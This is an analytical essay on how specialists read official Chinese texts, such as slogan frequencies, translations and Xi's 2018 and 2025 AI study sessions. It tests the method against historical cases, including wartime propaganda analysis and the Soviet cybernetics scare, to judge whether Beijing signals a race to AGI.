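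Cases where the party does not repeat a leader's phrases are more interesting. In 2014 Xi began arguing that the party should give national security the same priority as economic growth, which had ranked first. Wang finds that the party's collective documents kept growth first and its press made little use of Xi's phrases. In 2020 the leadership endorsed a finished version, "integrated approach to development and security". Chinese newspapers used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. Wang infers that other leaders had resisted for six years. They may have, but Xi tried three wordings in 2014, so officials may also have been waiting for him to settle on one.

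Wang concedes that an analyst in 2014 could not have known that anything was missing. The gap became visible only when the repetition began, which is a serious weakness in an early-warning method.

### How specialists read a text

Miller says readers need "large files and long memories", because a new sentence is informative only when compared with the previous one on the same subject. Before 2013 the party gave markets a "fundamental" role in allocating resources, and that year's decision changed the word to "decisive". Someone new to the subject would miss the change, because they wouldn't know that officials had repeated the old word for some twenty years.

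Specialists look for new phrases as well as changes to old ones. "Stable expectations" appeared three times in *People's Daily* in the first half of 2018 and 48 times in the second half, after the trade war with the United States had begun, according to a review of the year published by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). The increase suggests that the leadership was worried about confidence in the economy, even though the phrase sounds soothing.

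The same summer, Xi said that the party centre must be the ultimate authority, using an old idiom that has unpleasant associations with China's first emperor. China Media Project (2018), a research group then at the University of Hong Kong, reported that *People's Daily* repeated the idiom in July and August but not in September. One month's absence is weak evidence, but provincial party papers also used the idiom less over the rest of the year. Someone had probably decided that it did not help Xi.

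Drafters can also give a phrase more prominence without changing its wording. The 2021 Five-Year Plan had a single call to strengthen companies' place as the main force in innovation, and the 2026 plan gave the same idea a whole chapter. Murphy reads this as a tacit admission that the problem had persisted and was getting worse. Promotion to a heading therefore shows that leaders care more about an issue, which may be because their efforts on it are failing.

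The order of items in a list matters too. From 1964 officials always listed the "four modernizations" in the same order: agriculture, industry, science and technology, and national defence. In February 1981 the press moved industry to first place and kept it there. Miller points out that nobody explained the change. The consistency shows that it was deliberate, but an analyst still has to guess the reason.

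An article's weight also depends on its author's rank. A *People's Daily* editorial carries the most authority, followed by a "commentator" article, and both have the Central Committee's approval. Some articles appear under pen names that regular readers recognise, such as Ren Zhongping, which stands for important commentary by the paper. In 2015 Qu Qingshan, head of the party's history office, explained Xi's "Chinese Dream" under his own name in *Beijing Daily*, a city newspaper. Wang treats this as the view of an influential man who was not authorised to speak for the party.

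After a big meeting, party papers publish guides to the new wording. On 28 November 2013, two weeks after the decision on markets, the *People's Daily* website ran an article on how to understand the phrase "decisive role". Such articles are worth waiting for because they are written for the officials who must apply the phrase, and an outsider's first guess at its meaning is often wrong.

### Slogans that are everywhere

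Some phrases are so common in party texts that their presence means almost nothing. Qian Gang, who directed the China Media Project, devised a scale that measures how common a phrase is by counting the *People's Daily* articles that use it in a year. He explains the scale in *中共黨媒關鍵詞溫度測試* ("a temperature test for party media keywords"), on the website of RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster.

| Level | Articles in a year | Example from 2016 |
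|---|---|---|
| Blazing | 2,000 or more | "Belt and Road" (2,256) |
| Red hot | 500 to 1,999 | "Chinese Dream" (1,395) |
| Hot | 200 to 499 | "anti-corruption" (492) |
| Warm | 100 to 199 | "consultative democracy" (115) |
| Mild | 50 to 99 | "stability maintenance" (82) |
| Cold | Under 50 | "political system reform" (21) |

Qian checked the levels against leaders' names. From 1993 the party leader's name was always blazing and the premier's red hot, which suggests that the thresholds match real differences in status. He uses a phrase's share of all articles to compare usage over decades, because the paper has changed size.

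The "Belt and Road" is Xi's programme of overseas infrastructure. In 2016 an average of at least six articles a day mentioned it, so a province's use of the name in its fisheries plan revealed very little about fisheries. The scale is better at tracking a slogan's rise and fall. "Harmonious society", the slogan of Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao, dropped from 2,340 articles in 2006 to 64 in 2015. But a phrase can have authority and still appear rarely. Xi endorsed "governing the country according to the constitution" early in his rule and repeated it in 2014 and 2016, yet only 12 articles used it in 2016.

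Counting words within one document is less reliable than counting them across the press. Many foreign analysts noticed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 party congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and concluded that it had overtaken other priorities. Wang objects that repetition across the press shows officials responding to leaders, but repetition within a speech does not. In 2012 a Central Party School newspaper criticised Chinese readers for the same habit. China Media Project also points out that *wenti* (问题) can mean "issue", "question" or "problem", so a count of it mixes disasters with agenda items.

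Even simple word counts can differ. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing for DigiChina, found six mentions of AI in the previous Five-Year Plan. From that baseline, mentions rose nearly ninefold in the 2026 plan, not fivefold as VandeHei reported.

### What foreign readers miss

The biggest gap in the public record is the material the party does not publish. In August 2013 Xi told a propaganda conference that the collapse of a regime often begins with its ideology. The official summary omitted the remark, and foreigners could not see it at the time. An analyst relying on the summary would have thought Xi's aims were milder than they seemed to the officials in the room.

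Foreign analysts have far more Chinese publications to read than they once did, but other sources are closing to them. In 1970 China published 42 newspapers and 21 magazines, and one person could follow everything that mattered. By 2015 there were 1,906 newspapers and 10,014 magazines, many of which existed mainly to make money. Miller complains that specialists now know their own subject but lose sight of the whole. Foreigners are losing access to archives and officials, and a 2021 law restricts what data may leave China. Wang's newspaper counts come from CNKI, a large Chinese database that he searched in 2022. In April 2023 CNKI suspended foreign subscribers' access to several of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. An analyst who finds fewer Chinese papers on a subject must now ask whether researchers wrote fewer or CNKI restricted access to them.

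Most readers in Washington also depend on translations, which differ. CSIS translates 新型举国体制, the phrase for state-coordinated mobilisation behind chosen technologies, as "new national system". An editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 AI session lists two other translations, "new whole state system" and "new structure for leveraging national capabilities". Someone who searches English texts for one version will miss texts that use the others.

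Translation can even make a phrase seem to have changed when the Chinese has not. In 2018, DigiChina translated one phrase about AI as "secure, reliable, and controllable". English versions of the 2025 readout use "safe" or "safety" instead of "secure", though the Chinese word, 安全, is the same and covers both meanings. A reader comparing only the English might conclude that Beijing had shifted its focus from security to safety. The term for general AI, 通用人工智能, is even harder to translate, because it can mean either AGI or AI with many uses.

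## How well has reading official texts worked in the past?

Historians can check some past readings of official texts, because some of the governments that issued them later lost wars or opened their archives. The best test comes from the Second World War.

### Nazi broadcasts and the captured records

In February 1941 the United States set up a service under the Federal Communications Commission to monitor foreign radio. It later became the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service (FBIS). Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* quotes the service's first analytic report, which appeared on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The analysts wrote that Tokyo's radio had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace.

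The analysts spotted an omission because they knew how Tokyo's broadcasts had sounded in earlier crises. But these broadcasts contained no hint of a place or date, and one day was too little time for anyone to act.

Alexander George, a political scientist at RAND, made the most careful check of the wartime work. His book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) compares inferences that FCC analysts drew from German radio and newspapers with captured German documents and officials' private papers. Its 20 case studies also reconstruct the analysts' reasoning. *Propanal* (Terrazas 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of the field, reports that George found the successes far outweighed the failures.

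George (1956) says in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* that he chose his examples from cases where some verification was possible, so his score covers only claims that could be checked against the records. A claim that German morale was probably uneven is too vague to mark right or wrong. The score therefore reflects the analysts' firmer claims and doesn't show how often they had nothing useful to offer.

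The analysts had first hoped for a simple rule. The Nazis had prepared for some of their attacks with a build-up in the press, as the propagandist Hans Fritzsche later described in an affidavit for the Nuremberg tribunal. If the same build-up had come before every attack, analysts could have watched for the next one. But the build-up did not recur reliably enough, and George put more trust in what he called the indirect method. The analyst first works out what the propagandist is trying to achieve, then asks what the leaders must expect or intend for that aim to make sense. At each step she imagines changing one assumption and asks whether the propagandist's words would have been different. If they would have been the same, they are not evidence for her conclusion.

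In one of George's smaller cases, from spring 1943, Japan was threatening captured American bomber crews with trial and execution, and German newspapers reported the threats without suggesting that Germany might do the same. A government planning such trials would have had good reason to prepare its public for them. Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary on 10 May that Hitler did not intend to copy the Japanese, and that he, Goebbels, must keep the press from hinting otherwise.

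A larger case was whether Germany would launch another great summer offensive against the Soviet Union in 1943, as it had in the previous two years. In late May a senior American general returned from Washington believing that the Germans would soon attack on a "monstrous" scale. The propaganda analysts had judged otherwise, and George thought the records supported them. In his order of 13 March, Hitler spoke only of taking the initiative at certain sectors of the front. The battle at Kursk in July was enormous, but the German attack was limited compared with the offensives of 1941 and 1942.

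George was more cautious about Brazil, where German broadcasts had changed in tone in 1942. That May, Hitler approved a submarine attack in Brazilian waters for August, and in mid-August the submarines sank several Brazilian ships. The timing fits, but George could not show that anyone had coordinated the broadcasts with the naval plan.

He also classed events by how the public at home would react. Propagandists have reason to prepare people for a shock, such as a declaration of war or the arrest of senior leaders for treason. Good news, such as a victory or a larger food ration, needs less preparation. Leaders who doubt that a plan will succeed have reason to keep expectations low. A Chinese rush to build AGI would probably count as both good news and a doubtful plan, because few readers would need persuading to accept it and no leader could be sure it would work. The domestic press might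 therefore give less warning of it than of a war.

### The V-weapons

In 1943 Nazi speakers began promising revenge for Allied bombing. Goebbels threatened a "terrible reply", which two London newspapers treated as pure propaganda, according to Time's *The Enemy*. British officials also had physical evidence, structures in northern France that they believed were launching sites for a new kind of weapon, but the missiles took so long to appear that some senior officers suspected a hoax to draw bombers away from real targets.

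British propaganda analysts concluded that Germany's promised retaliation weapon was real. *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a CIA review of the 1959 book, explains their reasoning. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people on a matter this important, since the regime would have to answer for their disappointment. They also assumed that Goebbels would not promise retaliation more than three months before he could deliver it. Counting forward from the broadcasts, they estimated that the Germans intended to use the weapon in the early months of 1944.

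The analysts were right about the weapon. Goebbels's diary for 10 September 1943 partly supports their view that the programme had a timetable. Hitler had told him that British raids on the research station at Peenemünde and on the launching sites had set preparations back by four to eight weeks. But the first V-1 flying bombs did not hit London until June 1944, a week after D-Day. The analysts had probably read the German plan well, but it then slipped.

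Goebbels was honest about the existence of the weapon but much less so about its effects. In *The Question of Revenge*, Goebbels (1944) wrote that the first night had struck the English public with "paralyzing fear". His honesty about the weapon's existence gave analysts no reason to trust his account of its effects, because Germans would find out whether the bombs existed but could not check the mood in London.

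The American analysts did less well than the British on the V-weapons. They also missed German thinking about North Africa before the Allied landings there in November 1942. According to the CIA reviewer, nobody had briefed them to look for German worries about the region, so they kept searching the broadcasts for views on an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Someone reading Chinese texts only for signs of a race to AGI could miss a different decision in the same way.

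### China's warnings before it fights

After the war FBIS moved to the CIA, where its analysts soon applied the same method to Korea. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops had entered the country, other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 Chinese "volunteers". Terrazas reports that FBIS analysts put the force at 100,000 at least, and possibly several times more. They based this entirely on the unusual scale of the Chinese propaganda campaign, reasoning that Beijing would not mobilise a whole country's opinion behind a token force. By the middle of the month China had well over 200,000 soldiers in Korea, more than twice the FBIS minimum.

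The CIA also judged, in hindsight, that propaganda would have revealed Yugoslavia's 1948 break with Moscow some weeks in advance, and perhaps the Berlin blockade. These claims deserve little weight, because an analyst who knows what happened can nearly always find a sentence that seems to have predicted it. FBIS was more careful in its own reports, where it told readers to check any inference from propaganda against other evidence before accepting it.

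China's threats to use force are a better test, because there are more of them and they follow a recognisable form. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013) describes how they escalate. Beijing starts with routine diplomatic protests. If the dispute continues, it moves up to formal government statements, authoritative articles in *People's Daily* and speeches by leaders, and the wording goes from vague displeasure to increasingly explicit talk of force. The statements are meant first to make the other side stop and, if that fails, to justify the attack.

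China's 1950 message through the Indian ambassador, described earlier, came near the top of this ladder. Three days before the message, on 30 September, Premier Zhou Enlai had said in a public speech that the Chinese people would not stand by while imperialists invaded their neighbours. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought China was bluffing. President Truman thought the ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, was too friendly to Beijing, and suspected that the message was meant to influence a coming United Nations vote on Korea. The People's Republic was only a year old, so nobody in Washington could judge its threats by how it had acted after earlier ones.

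By the 1960s they could, and the record is mixed.

| When, and against whom | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1950, the US in Korea | Premier's speech, then a private message | War |
| From 1958, US patrols near the Chinese coast | Hundreds of numbered "serious warnings" | No war |
| September 1962, India | *People's Daily* editorial: "don't say we didn't warn you" | War within a month |
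| 1965–68, the US in Vietnam | Warnings against invading North Vietnam | No invasion, and no war with China |
| December 1978, Vietnam | Editorial saying that China's forbearance had limits | Chinese invasion in February 1979 |
| May 2019, the US in the trade war | Commentary on rare earths, again "don't say we didn't warn you" | No cut-off of exports that year |

The method looks excellent if we consider only the wars, since a clear warning came before each one, but much weaker if we consider all the warnings. The "serious warnings" over American patrols became so familiar that Russians still use "China's final warning" as a joke about empty threats. The phrase that came before two wars also appeared in a trade dispute, where it was at most a threat of economic retaliation. China restricted rare earth exports some years later, so even that case was not clearly a false alarm.

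China's warnings over Vietnam in 1965–68 are hard to judge for the same reason as Moscow's fears over Cuba in 1962. American leaders remembered Korea and kept their ground troops out of North Vietnam, so China never had to act on its warnings.

These warnings are also conditional, in that China tells its opponent which act it will punish. The ladder can therefore help analysts judge how China would react to, say, a blockade of Taiwan, or perhaps to new chip controls. It helps much less with a programme that Beijing would start for its own reasons and might prefer to hide.

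### The Soviet cybernetics alarm

The closest precedent for reading doctrine about computing as a sign of threat comes from the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, as a reactionary pseudoscience. *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how attitudes reversed after Stalin died in 1953. By 1959 the Soviet Academy of Sciences had a council on cybernetics, led by the engineer and admiral Aksel Berg.

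In October 1961 the Communist Party adopted a new programme, its first since 1919. It promised that cybernetics, electronic computers and control systems would be widely used in industry, construction, transport, research, planning and management. Berg's council published a volume for the occasion, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. Its contributors treated the whole Soviet economy as one control system and proposed regional computing centres that would collect economic data and eventually form a national network. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

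By the standards specialists apply to Chinese texts, this was strong evidence. The party had reversed its language on a whole science within a decade, and had done so in its most authoritative document. A national body was in charge of the subject, scientists had published a detailed plan, and the press was repeating the message.

John J. Ford, a Russian-speaking CIA analyst, led a group that followed Soviet cybernetics closely. Its reports drew attention to a Soviet plan for a "unified information net", and the warnings reached Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian serving as a special assistant to President Kennedy. In October 1962, Schlesinger wrote a memo to Attorney General Robert Kennedy predicting that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a radically new way of running production,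 with self-teaching computers managing entire enterprises or groups of industries. He concluded that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up an expert panel on cybernetics. No American crash programme followed, so the error did Washington little harm. Gerovitch has linked the scare to the early history of the internet, because the Pentagon's research agency began funding interactive computing at about the same time. The Pentagon had other reasons to fund that work, and the scare probably played only a small part in the decision.

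Soviet scientists did try to build the network. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who ran a military computing centre, proposed that civilian planners should share the army's computers, and he lost his party membership and his post as a result. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in the early 1960s. His design, described in Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), had a main centre in Moscow, about 200 centres in large cities, and up to 20,000 local terminals in factories and offices. Glushkov warned that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined and would cost at least 20 billion roubles over fifteen years.

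The plan then spent most of a decade in committees. The Central Statistical Administration and the state planning agency each wanted sole control of the economic data. Factory managers had little interest in a system that would let Moscow see their real stocks and output. When the Politburo took up the project on 1 October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against it. The members approved a much smaller scheme in which ministries and factories would install their own management systems. The ministries and factories installed a great many, but most could not exchange data with one another.

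The armed forces did better, and built working computer networks for air and missile defence. The Soviet Union fell further behind in civilian computing, and at the end of the 1960s its leaders chose to copy IBM's machines instead of developing their own designs. By 1970, the year in Schlesinger's forecast, the country had no national network and no self-teaching computer running an industry.

Ford's group was right that Soviet scientists had proposed a unified network and that the party had endorsed cybernetics. But it wrongly assumed that the country would carry out what the party endorsed, and it didn't ask which ministries would lose by it. The party programme set no budget and named no official who would answer for failure.

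The rest of the document should also have made them cautious. The party promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per person by 1970 and build the material basis of communism by 1980. Few people in the White House expected either. Anyone who believed the sentence about cybernetics needed a reason to trust it more than the sentences around it, and the technology's being new and slightly mysterious did not provide one.

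Ford helped to found the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964 and wanted his own government to take the subject more seriously. A Soviet lead was a strong argument for doing so, though that does not make his reports dishonest. People who sell AI systems or want more money for AI research have a similar interest today in reporting that Beijing is racing ahead.

One good objection to using this case against those who worry about China is that Soviet computing was weak, while China has a large technology industry and firms that train models not far behind the best American ones. Chinese leaders who made the same kind of promise would be much better able to keep it. The cybernetics case therefore doesn't settle whether China can build what it announces, but it shows that an announcement reveals little about the rivalries that will decide what gets built.

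### Teaching a machine to read *People's Daily*

All these judgements depended on experienced people, whose preferences and career interests could influence them. Some wartime scholars hoped to remove this influence by counting. Harold Lasswell ran a project at the Library of Congress that coded and tallied the content of foreign propaganda. According to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology*, FBIS analysts found his system too simplified and too slow for their deadlines. Computers have since made this kind of counting fast enough.

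In 2018 the economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong published the Policy Change Index in a working paper, *Reading China*. The index starts in 1951 and uses the full text of *People's Daily*. Chan and Zhong treat the newspaper's front page as a sign of what the party thinks most important. They train a program on past issues to predict which articles appear there, and if its predictions suddenly get worse, the party's priorities may have changed.

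Each quarter, Chan and Zhong use articles from the previous five years to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict from an article's text and other details whether it appeared on the front page. They test it on articles from those five years that it has not seen, and then on articles from the following quarter. The index is the difference between the two scores.

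The F1 score measures the program's performance and is lowered by both wrong picks and missed articles. It equals twice the number of correct picks, divided by the sum of the number of articles the program picked and the number that were really on the front page. In an invented example, 100 of the test articles were on the front page. The program picks 120 and gets 80 right, so its score is 160 divided by 220, or 0.73. In the next quarter it again picks 120, but only 55 are among the 100 real front-page stories. Its score drops to 0.50, so the index for that quarter is the difference, 0.23, which would be a large jump if the usual gap were 0.03.

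The index shows that something has changed but not what, so the analyst reads the stories that the program misclassified. Stories that it predicted would run on the inside pages but that editors put on the front page suggest a rising priority, and stories that it wrongly predicted would run on the front page suggest a falling one. This step requires knowledge of Chinese politics, although computing the index does not.

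Chan and Zhong found that the index rose ahead of several turning points, including the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958, and the economic reforms of 1978. It also picked up a slowdown in reform from about 2005. They trained the program for each quarter only on earlier articles, which is a strength because later articles could not influence the results.

The back-test still has a weakness, because the researchers already knew which events to look for. The index covered 271 quarters when they published it. Suppose it had jumped in 20 of them at random, and any jump in the year before a turning point counted as a success. Each turning point would then have about a 26 percent chance of being "predicted". Predicting three famous ones would be fairly impressive, since luck would do it only about one time in 55. It would be much less impressive if the three were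 picked from a longer list of candidates. Chinese history since 1951 has many, and people can argue about whether something like the slowdown of 2005 was a turning point at all.

False signals can have several causes. *People's Daily* has changed its number of pages more than once, which alters how editors use the first one. A disaster can also take over the front page for weeks without anyone having decided on a new policy. For example, because of the epidemic, a program trained on the previous five years of the paper would have correctly flagged the February 2020 issues as unusual.

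The index's reputation rests on past events it had already been fitted to explain. Its makers have no well-known success in publicly predicting a major policy change. Chan and Zhong came closest to a live test with a second index, which compared coverage of the 2019 Hong Kong protests with coverage of the 1989 Tiananmen protests to judge whether a similar crackdown was near. Beijing did not send in the army, but it imposed a national security law in June 2020, and the police made arrests under it. A warning would have been right or wrong depending on what counts as a crackdown, and the program had only one earlier crackdown to learn from.

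Large language models can read far more text than the 2018 program, and read it better. So far economists have mostly used them to describe existing policy rather than to forecast it. For example, *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (2025), by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, used a model to sort millions of government documents by the industries they favoured and the tools they used. This could save an analyst years of work.

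Testing whether such a model can forecast is also harder than it was with the older program. A model trained on most of the internet has been trained on accounts of the reforms China began in 1978, so if it is asked to "predict" them from 1977 newspapers, it may just reproduce those accounts. A fair test needs events from after the model's training ended, and major changes in Chinese policy are too rare to provide many of those quickly.

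### Why some readings came out right

The V-weapons case suggests that official statements can be useful for judging new technology as well as military threats. The British analysts read Goebbels's statements correctly even though the technology had no precedent. It helped that he was making a promise to his own public, who would know within months whether he had kept it. By contrast, the Soviet promise about cybernetics looked decades ahead and was so general that nobody would ever have to admit breaking it.

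It also mattered how much had to happen between the decision and the result. When China decided to attack Vietnam, it already had the army and could carry out the threat within weeks, without much help from people who disagreed. Glushkov's network needed fifteen years of cooperation from competing ministries. Official texts can be a good guide to what a leadership wants in both cases, but in the second case that is much less help in predicting the result.

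A dash for AGI would fall between a mobilisation and the Soviet network. Beijing could order firms to pool their chips within weeks, which would be closer to a mobilisation. Analysts should take seriously any text that requires something of that kind. A pledge to lead the world in general AI by 2035 resembles the Soviet party programme of 1961, however often newspapers repeat it.

Repeated phrases also help analysts only when they know what followed earlier uses. They can check what happened after *People's Daily* last told a neighbour not to say it hadn't been warned. But the official vocabulary of general AI is only a few years old, and no Chinese leadership has ever used it before either launching a crash programme or taking no action. Analysts therefore have no past frequency to apply, and a confident interpretation of a new phrase mostly reflects their prior beliefs.

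The RAND study of FBIS recommended keeping propaganda analysts separate from political analysts so that each could check the other. That would have helped in 1962, when the people who read the Soviet texts also cared most about the subject. It would be sensible now to give the Chinese documents to one team and the figures on chips and budgets to another, and to compare their conclusions only after both have written them down. George could score the wartime analysts because they had written down and dated their inferences. Few professional readers of Chinese AI documents now publish forecasts that could be scored the same way.

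## What did Xi Jinping's AI study sessions signal about self-reliance?

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Xi spoke at both, and Xinhua reported both in the same format. Between the sessions, OpenAI released ChatGPT, Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese startup DeepSeek produced a model close to the best American ones. The biggest change in Xinhua's 2025 report is the prominence of self-reliance (自立自强), the party's phrase for freeing Chinese technology from foreign suppliers. Analysts disagree about whether this emphasis means Beijing wants to overtake the United States or to protect itself from American pressure.

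### The two readouts side by side

The table compares the first readout, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), with the second, in the CSIS version.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The state of AI and its trends | Strengthening AI's development and regulation |
| Headline | Healthy development of new-generation AI | Self-reliance, practical application, healthy and orderly development |
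| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Competition | "Gain the initiative in global science and technology competition" | Take the lead and gain an advantage in AI |
| Foreign dependence | Core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | Self-reliance; the new whole-nation system; "autonomous, controllable" hardware and software |
| Hardware | No mention of chips | High-end chips and computing infrastructure |
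| AI techniques named | Deep learning, among others | None |
| Main uses | Industry, schools, hospitals, elder care, policing | Industry and scientific research |
| Other countries | Only as competitors | Help for the Global South; shared global rules |

In the 2018 text, Xi already wanted China to occupy "the high ground" in core technologies, so his 2025 call to gain an advantage was not a new ambition. The 2025 text added specifics about what China lacked. Xi told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, meaning the operating systems and programming tools that other programs need to run. He also admitted that China still had "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies.

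That admission is in Xinhua's Chinese text and the CSIS translation, but not in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. CSET's version includes the instruction to face "disparities" but not the sentence explaining what they are.

CSET's translation also makes Xi sound more aggressive. CSET translates his goal for China in AI as "win superiority", while CSIS translates it as "gain an advantage". The Chinese word is 优势 (*youshi*), which can mean either. CSET translated the same word as "advantages" a few paragraphs earlier, where Xi refers to the strengths of China's own system. Both translations are defensible, but an American official who reads only CSET's will be more alarmed.

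### What the drafters left out

The 2025 readout doesn't mention large language models or AGI, although every Politburo member must have heard of ChatGPT by then. Helen Toner of CSET found the omission notable in DigiChina's forum on the session. It is odder because Xi named deep learning in 2018, when that was the leading technique.

The omission is only weak evidence that the leadership did not care about such models. Four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator for companies that build large models, as United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, noted in July 2026. The Politburo had also used the Chinese term for general AI in a readout of April 2023, so the drafters had an approved phrase. Perhaps they wanted a text that would not become outdated, or one that would not alarm Washington. But they did not use the session to tell officials to pursue AGI, so an official who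 wanted to build an AGI park could not cite it as support.

Toner also saw a signal in the choice of lecturer, since Zheng is an older machine-learning researcher who works on computer vision and pattern recognition. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* adds that he helped found China's first AI research institute in 1986 and started a driverless-vehicle competition. But Gao, the 2018 lecturer, was best known for work on video compression, which was unlikely to be the Politburo's main interest. Both men were eminent members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Officials help choose the lecturer and clear the text, so seniority may have counted for more than research interests.

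### From Mao's phrase to Xi's

Mao's word for self-reliance was 自力更生 (*zili gengsheng*), roughly "regeneration through one's own efforts". He used it in 1945, after the Nationalist government had blockaded the Communist Party's base areas for years. He said the party hoped for foreign aid but could not depend on it. The phrase took on a harsher meaning after 1960, when Moscow withdrew its technical advisers from China. It lost prominence after 1978, when Deng Xiaoping's reforms brought in foreign factories and equipment. From 2006 the favoured slogan was "indigenous innovation".

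Xi revived the old phrase "self-reliance" in 2018. On 26 April, ten days after Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, he told people at technology firms in Wuhan that China had built its atomic bomb by its own efforts and must again rely on itself. In September, touring the north-east, he said that protectionism abroad was forcing China into self-reliance, and that this was not a bad thing. Five weeks later, the readout of the first AI session did not contain the phrase. Xi evidently did not yet see AI as a field in which China was dangerously dependent on foreign suppliers.

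The current wording, 自立自强, literally "stand on one's own feet and make oneself strong", became central in October 2020, when the Central Committee called self-reliance in science and technology the "strategic support" for national development. Earlier that year, Washington had cut off Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, from chips made with American tools. The party added "high-level" to the phrase in 2021. That year's Five-Year Plan used the phrase in the body of a part headed "innovation-driven development", while the 2026 plan puts it in the heading of Part Three, according to the contents list in the Chinese text on NPC Observer.

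The new wording is more ambitious than Mao's. His phrase was about managing without outsiders, while "make oneself strong" can also describe a country that expects to lead. The new phrase is hard to interpret partly because it was coined under foreign pressure but also expresses ambition.

Calls for self-reliance are now also routine. In October 2025 the science minister presented all four of the coming plan's innovation tasks as ways to speed up self-reliance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese sci-tech minister outlines innovation plans for 2026-2030 period* (2025). The readout of the Politburo's economic meeting on 28 April 2026 repeated the call alongside exchange rates, unpaid business debts and pig prices, as Sing Tao Headline's *中央政治局籲深入整治「內捲式」競爭 全面實施AI+行動* (2026) reported. Another mention of self-reliance therefore has almost no value as an indicator.

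### The new whole-nation system and the bomb

In 2025 Xi asked officials to make full use of the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), meaning state-coordinated mobilisation behind chosen technologies. The older "whole-nation system" describes how China trained Olympic athletes and carried out the "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星) programme, in which the "bombs" were nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them.

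That project is China's own example of a crash programme. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to hand over a sample atomic bomb it had promised. China continued alone through a famine, and Chen Yi, the foreign minister, is supposed to have said that it would build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers. From 1962 a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries, factories and army units to supply whatever the project needed. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970.

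Party leaders like the story because it shows a poor country succeeding after a foreign power cut it off. The "new whole-nation system" differs from a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI, though an analyst could easily mistake it for one. The Central Committee's 2019 decision placed the system "under the conditions of a socialist market economy", and in 2022 a reform commission chaired by Xi approved rules for it. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing in the DigiChina forum, describes the system as combining strong state organisation and money with an acceptance that the market, not the government, delivers the breakthroughs.

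The 2025 readout supports her. Xi wanted an innovation system in which companies lead and work with universities, research institutes and users. The 2022 party congress report had already called for company-led research partnerships, so Geopolitechs overstates the change when it calls this the first time the top leadership had explicitly endorsed such a role for companies. The endorsement does seem to have been new for AI. In 1962 no company could have led such work, and the state was the bomb's only customer.

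Neither AI readout mentions the bomb programme. A mention would have been weak evidence of a crash programme anyway, because officials invoke the bomb programme's "spirit" in speeches about all kinds of science. A body with the powers of Zhou's commission would be much stronger evidence.

### Where the plan puts its strongest words

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, contains the strongest mobilising language in any recent Chinese plan for technology. A section of Chapter 8 headed "Victory in the Battle for Key Core Technologies" commits the government to "unconventional measures" that will drive "decisive breakthroughs". These quotations come from *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform. Xinhua's *China to make breakthroughs in core technologies, achieve sci-tech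 self-reliance* (2026) gives the official English as "extraordinary measures". The sentence containing this commitment was already in the party's recommendations for the plan.

The wording covers six technologies: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears instead in the chapter's next section, beside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, where the government promises to strengthen its "strategic technology deployment" and speed up breakthroughs in theory. That is ordinary language for a Chinese plan. If the leadership had decided to put AGI ahead of everything else, the list of six would have been an obvious place to say so.

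But two of the six, chips and basic software, are what Xi asked for at the 2025 session. The plan's list of AI tasks also starts with AI chips and the software to run them. A government secretly racing to AGI might well write the plan this way, mobilising openly for chips but saying little about their intended use, particularly after its experience with Made in China 2025.

Most of the list is easier to explain as import replacement. The plan directs the measures at "weak links in industrial and supply chains", and foreign firms have long dominated the supply of the best chipmaking equipment, precision machine tools and laboratory instruments. China already makes its own AI models. Biomanufacturing, which uses cells and enzymes to make chemicals and medicines, fits less well, since foreign suppliers don't dominate it to the same degree. Its inclusion suggests officials were also choosing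 industries they expect to grow.

The measures are less extraordinary than the word suggests. They include open competitions for projects, special arrangements for assigning skilled people, prizes, and subsidies that firms receive after they succeed, and the government only promises to "explore" some of them. The passage gives no sum of money or deadline. One of the plan's main indicators is growth in research spending of more than 7 percent a year, but this target is expected, not binding, and such spending grew by 9.1 percent in 2025. Judged against the earlier examples, the passage is an aspiration, though it specifies its sectors unusually clearly.

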